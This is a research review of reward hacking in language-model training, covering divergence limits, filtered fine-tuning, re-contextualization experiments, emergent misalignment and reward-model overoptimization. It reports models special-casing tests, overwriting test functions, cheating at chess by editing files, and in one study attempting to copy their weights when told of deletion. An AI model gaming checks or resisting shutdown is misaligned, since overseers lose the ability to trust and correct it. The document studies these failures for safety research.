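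This search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack a reward model. They fed token sequences directly to the reward model, so even nonsense could score well. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The score from a separate reward model rose at first, then fell while the attacked model's score kept climbing. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text but produce extreme scores once a policy is trained against it.

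Light tails aren't enough either, because Kwa and colleagues' positive result also requires errors to be independent of quality. In their example, a grader makes errors only on mediocre responses. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses that the grader overrated, even though the errors are light-tailed. They consider independence unlikely in practice and suggest that its absence is why optimizing light-tailed reward models still lowers true quality.

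### Does a probability cap avoid the problem?

A cap prevents the unlimited proxy gains, because if no response becomes more than *C* times as likely, the average of a non-negative reward can grow at most *C*-fold. Zhang and colleagues prove that for best-of-*n*, the gain grows more slowly, only as a power of log *n*, across a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. Both results limit how far the proxy can rise, but neither guarantees that the responses that raise it are good.

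Kwa and colleagues answer that question with a second model of optimization, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This is a quantilizer, so any given threshold caps how much a response's probability can rise. If the proxy's errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected responses back to that of the base policy. If the errors instead have tails lighter than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

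Suppose true quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the grader adds 100 points by mistake to one response in a thousand. Filtering for the top 10% keeps all the misgraded responses, but they make up only 1% of what remains, and average quality rises to 1.7. In the top 1%, 10% of responses are misgraded and average quality is 2.4. The top 0.1% consists entirely of misgraded responses, so average quality falls back to 0, while the average proxy reward is about 100.

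The cap holds at every stage of this example, since the mistakes become 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as likely. The quantilizer's bound on rare harms therefore still holds when errors are heavy-tailed, but it doesn't guarantee that selection improves anything.

### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

Limiting the χ² (chi-squared) divergence gives more protection than a KL budget but less than a cap. The χ² divergence is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the new policy's responses, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀. An inequality in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) implies that an event with base probability *p* can rise to a probability of at most √((1 + χ²)*p*). Best-of-64 has a χ² divergence of at most 31.3. Any policy within that budget can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit to at most 0.57%, compared with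 27% for the equivalent KL budget and 0.0064% for the cap.

Zhang and colleagues place all three limits in one family, the Rényi divergences, indexed by an order α. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of 1 + χ², and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. Suppose the order is finite and above 1, and the budget is too small to allow only top-scoring responses. The best policy then gives each response a weight proportional to (*R* − *t*)^(1/(α − 1)) if its reward *R* is above a threshold *t*, and zero otherwise. Order 2 gives the linear χ² weights described earlier. As the order grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the weights above the threshold become equal and the policy becomes a filter.

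In the token attack, penalties of orders 2 and 4 stopped the separate reward model's score from falling. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they made a reward heavy-tailed by raising it to powers of up to 10. But they used the same coefficient for every order, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than a lower-order one, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall.

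Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of *r* > 0 under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain in its own standard deviations under that policy. Then, for any policy that stays within the base policy's support,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*.

The theorem also covers reweighting, because a cap of *C* keeps the χ² divergence at or below *C* − 1. On the prime-number prompt, the correlation is 0.977, and the pass/fail filter has a χ² divergence of 2.23. The bound guarantees that at least 85% of the filtered policy's programs are correct, and 96.8% actually are. The theorem gives no guarantee on a prompt where the model never writes a correct program, because the true reward doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined.

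The guarantee also disappears under strong selection. With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed true gain is at least 0.42 standard deviations for best-of-8 and at least 0.19 for best-of-16. For best-of-32, the lower bound is negative, so it no longer rules out a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and χ² penalties in five environments with flawed proxy rewards. In the RLHF experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty scored 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The researchers chose each coefficient using the true reward, which developers normally can't do.

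In the insulin-control task, the choice between KL and χ² mattered less than what the penalty compared. Penalizing differences in the policy's actions gave no improvement over the base policy with either measure. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions while glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each combination of situation and action cut the losses by about a third, with little difference between KL and χ². Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing these frequencies for a language model that writes one response and stops, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

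### When the base policy is only a prediction

These limits all measure distance from the base policy, so they depend on how that policy behaves. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) observe that KL penalties can work well in RLHF when the reference policy is good enough, and they study tasks where it isn't.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a problem that remains even when the model learned from entirely trustworthy people. A model that predicts their behaviour must give some probability to actions they would never take, because its data can't rule them out. A policy can then have a small KL divergence from the model but an infinite one from the people's actual behaviour.

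A stronger theorem covers an idealized Bayesian predictor that favours behaviours a short computer program can describe. After any event the predictor has never seen, a policy can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking with a limited KL penalty. The size of that penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the new behaviour, not on how safely the people acted. More data helps only by making simple unseen events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

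Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model without chat training. An agent trained with PPO wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy. They therefore built a network whose total KL divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

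The agent learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, so the agent got a steady reward when both sides stayed silent. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence once the conversation had fallen silent. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of transcript comparisons. Cohen and colleagues ran only a few agents and discarded one 10-nat run that had learned too little.

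A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token, so behaviour can change completely even when the KL divergence per token is low. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total KL divergence.

Reweighting has the same weakness, because its cap is a multiple of the base model's probability for a behaviour, not the human probability. A 10-nat KL budget allows complete silence if the base model's probability for it is at least e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Starting from 1 in 22,000, one round of best-of-64 could raise the probability to at most 0.3%. But if people behaved that way only once in a billion conversations, 0.3% would still be about three million times the human rate.

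Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that considers several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of those models is accurate, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so a KL budget or cap measured from it also holds relative to the people. The imitator's probabilities sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to train such an imitator.

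## Can a model learn to game from samples that contain no gaming?

A neural network departs from exact reweighting because it uses the same parameters for all prompts and responses. Training it on one text therefore changes the probability of many others, which may include exploits that never appeared in the samples.

How much this weakens the case for reweighting depends on whether the training data contain exploits and where those exploits came from. A developer may remove every exploit before fine-tuning, keep exploits that the model sampled itself, or train on exploits that people or another model wrote. The strongest prediction from the support argument is for data with no exploits, and the argument was not meant to cover exploits that the model did not sample itself.

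### How an update reaches other prompts

Suppose the model takes one gradient step of size η on a sampled response *y*′ to a prompt *x*′, with weight *w*. The step changes the parameters by η*w* ∇log π(*y*′ | *x*′). To a first approximation, the log-probability of another response *y* to another prompt *x* then changes by

η*w* ∇log π(*y* | *x*) · ∇log π(*y*′ | *x*′).

This product is zero for different prompts in a tabular model, where each prompt has its own parameters, but it usually isn't zero in a network. If the parameter changes that make an honest program more likely on one problem also make a lookup table more likely on another, training on the honest program increases gaming, even if the data contains no lookup tables.

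*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) works out this formula token by token for policy gradients. Part of the product depends on how similar the network's internal features are for the two texts. When those features point in broadly the same direction, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context. Tomihari found that the similarity between features of different samples averaged 0.61 in one small open model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A word that earns reward on one prompt therefore tends to become more likely on others too.

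Supervised fine-tuning follows a similar formula, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses to study why models refuse harmless requests. The two kinds of training weight samples differently, but in both, how an update spreads from one text to another depends on how similar the texts are.

One protection still holds in a network. If a filter removes every exploit and keeps everything else, the first step of filtered fine-tuning lowers the average rate of gaming on the training prompts, given enough samples and a small enough step. This is true whatever the network's design, because the first step is the same as that of REINFORCE and so follows the gradient of the acceptance rate, which in this case is one minus the rate of gaming.

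This result requires the model to sample and train on the same prompts. In that case, training on its own unfiltered samples produces an average update of zero, so all of the change comes from removing the exploits. When the samples come from a different prompt, even unfiltered training changes the model, because it moves behaviour under the training prompt towards behaviour under the sampling prompt. If the sampling prompt encouraged gaming, this shift can outweigh the effect of the filter.

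### Honest answers to a prompt that encourages gaming

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with the tests for each solution, and made one of the tests incorrect. A program could pass every test only by special-casing, which means returning the wrong output that the incorrect test expected for its particular input. They counted any program that did this as an exploit.

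To generate the samples, the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and warning that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of its answers were exploits. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem and kept one that a second language model judged honest, dropping any problem on which all ten were exploits. They searched the remaining answers by hand and removed two or three exploits that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning followed by a program.

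They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the original system prompt, which encouraged gaming, and another copy with that encouragement removed. They call the second procedure re-contextualization. Both copies then attempted new problems from the same source, with and without the encouraging prompt.

The copy trained with the original prompt gamed less than before. The re-contextualized copy gamed significantly more, although every program it had trained on was honest. It gamed nearly as often as a model trained only on exploits with the original prompt in place. Training only on exploits without the prompt raised gaming the most.

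Exact reweighting would not produce this increase, so it must come from how the network generalizes. Changing the prompt does make some responses much more common in the data than they would be under the training prompt, as reflection did in the experiments by McKee-Reid and colleagues. But the filter gives every exploit a weight of zero, so an exact fit would eliminate gaming on the training problems and leave it unchanged on new ones.

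A commenter objected to the comparison with training on exploits. Leaving the encouraging prompt in place during that training may teach a model to follow the prompt rather than to game in general, so re-contextualization could come close to its effect without inducing much gaming. This weakens the claim that honest data are nearly as harmful as exploits, but the increase in gaming over the untrained model doesn't depend on the comparison.

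Undetected exploits probably don't explain the effect. With only 146 examples, the researchers could check much of the data themselves. They also first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge whether it was an exploit. However, the labels were perfect only about special-casing, so answers could still contain ordinary bugs. One of ten randomly chosen answers they published is a program that should count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 1 for the list 0, 1, which is already sorted.

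The copy trained with its original prompt more closely matches ordinary filtered fine-tuning, and the filter worked for that copy. Azarbal and colleagues say re-contextualization is almost certainly not why leading models game their graders today. But their result matters whenever developers sample with hints, special instructions or several rounds of feedback and then train without them.

### Why did honest answers increase gaming?

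Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning. In the filtered data, the model mentioned the tests in 50% of its reasoning traces, said in 32% that it intended to pass them, and noticed in 20% that one was wrong. In one trace, the model was asked for a program to find the smallest of three numbers and saw that the first test expected 20 when the answer was 0. It considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test but wrote a correct program. Fine-tuning on this response reinforces both the idea of working around the test and the decision not to.

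Most traces were less suspicious than this. Of the ten random answers, the researchers labelled two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

They also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Re-contextualization raised gaming in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already gamed often before training. In every model, it led to more gaming than training with the original prompt did.

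The same data could make one model game more and another game less. Suppose a model games only after its reasoning mentions the tests. Training brings the share of answers that mention them to 50%, as in the data, and halves the chance that such an answer ends in an exploit. If a model initially mentions the tests in 10% of answers and games in 40% of those, its gaming rate rises from 4% to 10%. If it starts at 90% and 60%, its gaming rate falls from 54% to 15%. Fitting the data exactly would bring both rates to zero, because none of the reasoning in the data leads to an exploit.

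These numbers are invented, but they match another commenter's suggestion that models have stronger prior habits about final answers than about reasoning. Training would then change the reasoning more than the answers, and the model would tend to act on its new reasoning. Alex Turner, who proposed the experiment, thinks it supports the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever led to it. Another commenter replied that the experiment shows only that training reinforces the written reasoning. The update might make the model produce the same text through a different internal computation, without strengthening the computation that originally produced it.

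Subliminal learning could also contribute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which a model prompted to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats, though the data never mention them. If something similar happened here, training on the honest programs could pass on a tendency to game. Azarbal and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because they expected subliminal effects not to carry over to different base models, and re-contextualization affected all of them. They acknowledge that subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

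Later work adds evidence that students can pick up a teacher's habits from samples that don't openly show them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained student models on the outputs of teachers with unusual habits. Removing the examples that openly displayed a habit did not significantly change how often the students admitted to it when questioned. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student agents picked up a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records that had passed a keyword safety filter.

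Both studies use a teacher that already has a trait the student lacks. In ordinary filtered fine-tuning, the teacher is the student's own latest version, so it has no such trait to pass on unless the developers change the prompt. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full network. The paper notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this explanation applies to GPT-4o-mini.

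A third explanation is that the filter may remove the problems where the model is most likely to game. On a problem that offers little opportunity to game, talking about gaming without doing it may be the most gaming-like response available, so the remaining data could still push the model towards gaming overall. The commenter who proposed this gave an 80% chance that keeping one honest answer per problem would at least halve the effect in models other than GPT-4o-mini.

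Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had already selected answers this way. Their procedure dropped a problem only if all ten answers were exploits. If the model games a problem half the time, all ten are exploits about 0.1% of the time, and even if it games the problem 90% of the time, all ten are exploits only 35% of the time. The filter therefore removed few problems except those where gaming was almost certain, so this explanation matters less than the commenter first supposed.

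The most informative test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. One commenter expected most of the increase to disappear, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the test would be valuable. They predicted that selecting answers whose reasoning didn't mention the tests would cut the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. These are forecasts, so it is still uncertain how much visible reasoning and hidden transfer each contribute.

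### When the model samples the exploits itself

In ordinary expert iteration, the proxy reward selects exploits, so even under the support argument they will spread on the prompts where the model finds them. A 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo tested whether they also spread to other tasks. It used four training datasets with flawed rewards. In one, a user stated an opinion and asked whether the model shared it, and the model earned the reward by agreeing. Four held-out datasets had different and more serious ways to game the reward.

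The researchers gave the model no written exploits to copy. They first taught it to reason in a hidden scratchpad that the reward ignored, then ran 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model gave five answers to each of 100 prompts from every training dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

Gaming on the held-out datasets became 2.6 times as frequent on average. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point on a task about an email assistant to 19 on one about choosing between pieces of code. After training, the scratchpads more often contained reasoning about what the other person believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. The researchers suggest that this kind of reasoning made gaming spread from one task to another. Azarbal and colleagues later suggested a similar explanation for their own results.

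An exact fit would have left the rate on the held-out prompts unchanged, because the model never trained on them. The probability caps don't apply to those prompts either. The 2.6-fold rise was still modest, since best-of-5 could have raised an exploit's probability by more than that in a single round on a training prompt. The figure compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the flawed rewards from the other effects of 15 rounds of fine-tuning. All the tasks were also easy multiple-choice questions, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand the harder environments that the researchers built.

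The same project trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on exploits that another model had written, mixed with tasks where honest behaviour earned the highest reward. Gaming on held-out datasets rose by 1.3 to 2.0 times. The results were similar when the model was trained on sycophantic answers that a model had produced naturally, so the spread of gaming to new datasets didn't depend on artificial examples.

More recent models differ in how readily gaming spreads from one type of exploit to others. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Its report, *Investigating reward hacking*, found that Qwen models fine-tuned on some types gamed the held-out types significantly more only when explicitly asked to. Gaming spread much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. Limiting which exploits a model samples may therefore protect one model fairly well on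 new tasks and another hardly at all.

### When another model supplies the exploits

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it is trained on harmless exploits. GPT-4o wrote 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of task. In each, a user asks for something such as a poem, an email or a simple function, and says how the answer will be scored. The assistant then writes a poor answer that scores well, for example by packing an email with polite phrases. The researchers removed dialogues in which the assistant was dishonest or gave harmful advice.

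After fine-tuning on the dialogues, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen models gamed new scoring rules. They preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that always returned the maximum. GPT-4.1 also tried to cheat in 94% of chess games against a program whose files it could edit, even without a prompt to cheat. When told to cheat, it succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 27% before training, though a control model trained on ordinary answers had a similar problem.

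GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. It sometimes described plans for a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, or tried to copy its weights when told it would be deleted. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Such behavior was generally less frequent than in models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice. Training only on the coding dialogues did not produce it, but training on the full range of tasks did, even when the researchers diluted the exploits heavily with ordinary dialogues.

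Other experiments confirm that gaming spreads from small or mild examples. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 605 of the exploits mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. On 150 held-out tasks, its gaming score rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting a quarter of the exploits before training left the score almost unchanged, so a filter that catches only some exploits may help little. The model showed almost no emergent misalignment.

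*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini to game tasks where gaming caused minor harm. The rate of successful gaming then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where it caused serious harm. The tasks all had a similar structure, which probably made transfer easier.

None of this contradicts the support argument, because the exploits didn't come from the trained model's own samples. GPT-4o could supply texts that GPT-4.1 would almost never have written, and no cap based on GPT-4.1's probabilities limits how often they appear in the data. But the experiments do show that a model trained on exploits may learn something broader, such as writing for the scoring rule at the expense of the task. The cap on a sampled exploit limits only that exploit on that prompt.

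In OpenAI's *Emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects made models broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. So the rise in gaming that Azarbal and colleagues found seems to need something besides honest answers, such as reasoning produced under a different instruction.

### Policy gradients have the same problem

Policy-gradient training also changes shared parameters, so gaming should spread from its samples too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool by defining its own test function. All the training used a system prompt describing a programmer. Before training, the model never gamed the grader in their tests.

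| Evaluation prompt | Gaming after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Programmer (used in training) | 49.8% |
| No system prompt | 41.8% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% |
| Explicit instruction not to game | 53.6% |

The exploit was equally common under the training prompt and under an instruction that forbade it. *Steering RL Training* (2025) studied the same loophole and found that a model trained with GRPO eventually tried to overwrite the test function on nearly every problem, including those it solved correctly.

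Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on written exploits under a helpful-assistant prompt. Qwen3-4B then gamed 69.0% of held-out tasks under that prompt and an average of 69.5% under others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 87.9% and 87.1%. Both models therefore gamed about as often under other prompts as under the one used in training. These rates aren't comparable with those for GRPO, because the data and the measure of gaming differed.

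OpenAI's *Emergent misalignment* reports that reinforcement learning can make a reasoning model broadly misaligned, so the wider kind of spread isn't specific to supervised training either.

The negative weights in policy-gradient methods have some effect on exploits that were never sampled. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves most of the freed probability to the single most likely response and makes other unlikely responses even less likely. This would tend to make a rare exploit rarer, but would make an exploit more common if it was already the model's most likely answer. Filtered fine-tuning has no such effect, so whether it spreads gaming further than policy-gradient methods do could depend on how common the exploit already is.

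Developers often combine policy-gradient training with imitation of the model's own outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning rewarded a playful style under a "Nerdy" personality. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned creatures such as goblins, and this habit spread to conversations without that personality. OpenAI explains that reusing the model's outputs as supervised training data can make such a habit more frequent in the next set of outputs. An exploit could follow the same route from policy-gradient training into imitation data, although the goblin habit was not itself a case of gaming.

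Zhao and colleagues limited the spread by adding a KL penalty that compares the model with its original version when it has no system prompt, while reward training continues under the programmer prompt. This cut gaming under GRPO to at most 0.2% on every prompt and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty, applied under the training prompt, also eliminated gaming, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

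When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on written exploits, the same kind of penalty reduced gaming under other prompts but not under the training prompt, where Qwen3-4B still gamed 74.2% of tasks. They suggest that this result differs from the GRPO one because written examples teach the exploit directly, whereas GRPO has to sample it first, which the penalty makes less likely. If so, the penalty should also help in expert iteration, which has to sample an exploit before it can reinforce it.

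## What happens when both families optimize the same learned reward model?

A learned reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, and it rarely has one clear exploit like the lookup table. Training against it usually improves a policy for a while and then makes it worse, and researchers call this harmful stage overoptimization. Measuring it requires a second score that is closer to the truth than the reward model's, and collecting enough human ratings for this is expensive.

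### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the language model is gaming the proxy.

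They compared best-of-*n*, using up to 60,000 draws per prompt, with PPO, which had no KL penalty in most runs. Both scores average zero for the initial policy, so an average above or below zero is a gain or loss relative to that policy.

One prompt in the best-of-*n* experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. With 30,000 draws, it was a pothole, which scored well on both. Scores on individual prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

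### Two curves

Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score *R* as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

PPO: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The coefficients *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger *b* means gains turn into losses sooner. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to about 10 nats. The PPO formula probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

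Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. Best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and loses all its gains at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. PPO peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and loses all its gains at *e* times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. So PPO declines more gradually, even when distance is measured relative to each method's own peak.

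Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Selecting on a noisy score always selects some noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't make it fall. They think the fall, represented by *b*, comes mostly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, because this was true of every length in its training data.

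Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse how much damage such errors do under selection. They study soft best-of-*n*, the randomized version of best-of-*n* with a temperature β. Their measure of the proxy's error is

β log E[exp((*R*\* − *R*)²/β)],

where *R*\* is the true reward, *R* is now the proxy reward and the average is over the base policy. For large β this is close to the mean squared error. As β approaches zero and selection becomes ordinary best-of-*n*, it approaches the largest squared error on any response, however rare. In their experiments, softer selection reduced overoptimization, especially when the proxy was poor.

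### Gaming per nat and gaming at the end of training

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so PPO had usually done less harm at a given number of nats past the peak. But they warn against using KL divergence to compare how much two different methods have optimized.

Doubling *n* adds at most about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence of best-of-*n*, whereas doubling the number of PPO steps without a KL penalty roughly quadruples the divergence. Some of PPO's divergence is also unrelated to reward. If a policy drifts towards different wording that leaves both scores unchanged, its gaming per nat falls without making the final model any safer.

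Developers care about the model they have when training stops. A method that produces half as much gaming per nat but moves the model 20 times as far from its starting point may produce much more gaming overall.

Comparing the methods at the same proxy score avoids part of this problem, because both optimize that score. Gao and colleagues found the methods much more alike on this measure. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but its gold score later peaked higher than that of best-of-*n*. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had similarly found that, at a given average reward, human labellers rated best-of-*n* and PPO summaries about equally, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

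Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not change the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty only made a run settle earlier, much like stopping it early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

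Laidlaw and colleagues got better policies with a KL penalty, but the two results are compatible. They compared policies at the end of training, and a run without a penalty might have done as well if they had stopped it sooner.

### Newer experiments with the same proxies

Researchers have reused this design to test fixes for overoptimization, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which also uses best-of-*n* and PPO. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison of selection and policy gradients. It uses "rent" to mean proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support, by analogy with economics, where rent is income that a firm gains without producing anything of value.

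They built policies and proxies from Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gold score was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. For the main comparison, they paired Qwen and Llama policies with Qwen and Llama proxies that ranked held-out pairs equally well, with about 80% accuracy. Best-of-*n* drew up to 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The policy-gradient method was RLOO, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They ran it for 600 steps with a small KL penalty.

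Their main measure, the capture index, is 1 minus the ratio of the gold gain to the proxy gain. It is 0 when the gold score rises as much as the proxy score and 1 when the proxy score rises but the gold score does not. A negative value means the gold score rose more than the proxy score.

| Policy and proxy | Best-of-*n*, 4 nats | RLOO, 4 nats | RLOO, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
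| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

At 4 nats, RLOO wasted less of its proxy gain than best-of-*n* in three of the four pairings, and about half as much on average. It wasted more in all four by the end of training, when the Qwen policies had moved 112 to 119 nats from their starting point and the Llama policies 179 to 261. Best-of-*n* would need about 10⁴⁹ draws per prompt to move 112 nats, so in practice it stays much closer to the starting point than RLOO does.

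The comparison at 4 nats is weaker evidence about the methods than it seems. RLOO moves so quickly that a pilot run passed 4 nats before the first measurement, so the researchers had to start measuring every 10 steps. If RLOO gains proxy reward more slowly per nat, as PPO did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, then at 4 nats it had also optimized less. The RLOO estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of roughly ±0.1.

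Neither method made the gold score collapse. Under best-of-*n* with up to 256 draws, it did not rise and then fall. Under RLOO, it levelled off while the proxy score kept climbing, and it fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this small drop to the KL penalty, because the drop was larger in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty than in runs with stronger ones. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, since a penalty that acts like early stopping would also prevent a late decline.

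The type of gaming also differed. Wang and colleagues removed formatting such as headings and bullet points from the final responses of the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen proxy. This eliminated 35% of the unsupported reward that training had added. Formatting had contributed nothing at step 100 or under best-of-*n*. The policy therefore learned to exploit formatting during RLOO training, but the experiment doesn't show whether the difference from best-of-*n* came from the method or from RLOO's much greater distance from the initial policy.

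Other exploits were already common before RLOO training. The Llama policy initially left 21% of simple factual questions unanswered, and after training against the Llama proxy it left 98% unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Limiting training to the policy's own samples would not have prevented this. If each sample had a 21% chance of not answering, and the proxy ranked those responses first, best-of-16 would also leave 98% of the questions unanswered.

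The quality of the proxy had a large effect. With best-of-64, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.25 for 20,000 pairs and 0.17 for 80,000. The total drop of 0.25 is larger than the average difference between the two methods at 4 nats. Gao and colleagues also found that training the proxy on more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, under both best-of-*n* and PPO.

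### The best reward model depends on the optimizer

The same experiment gives early, mixed evidence on whether the two families rank proxies alike. For the Qwen policy, the Qwen proxy had the lower capture index under best-of-*n*, but the Llama proxy did under RLOO at 4 nats. For the Llama policy, the Llama proxy did better under both methods at 4 nats, but by step 600 the Qwen proxy was slightly better. Several of these differences are small. A clearer result, under both methods, is that the Llama policies waste more than the Qwen policies. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the Llama policy was weaker to begin with and offered less real improvement.

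*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests many more reward models, but it measures task performance instead of a gold score. The benchmark checks how often a reward model prefers a correct response to incorrect ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with task performance under best-of-16. When 17 of them were used for PPO training, very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similar performance.

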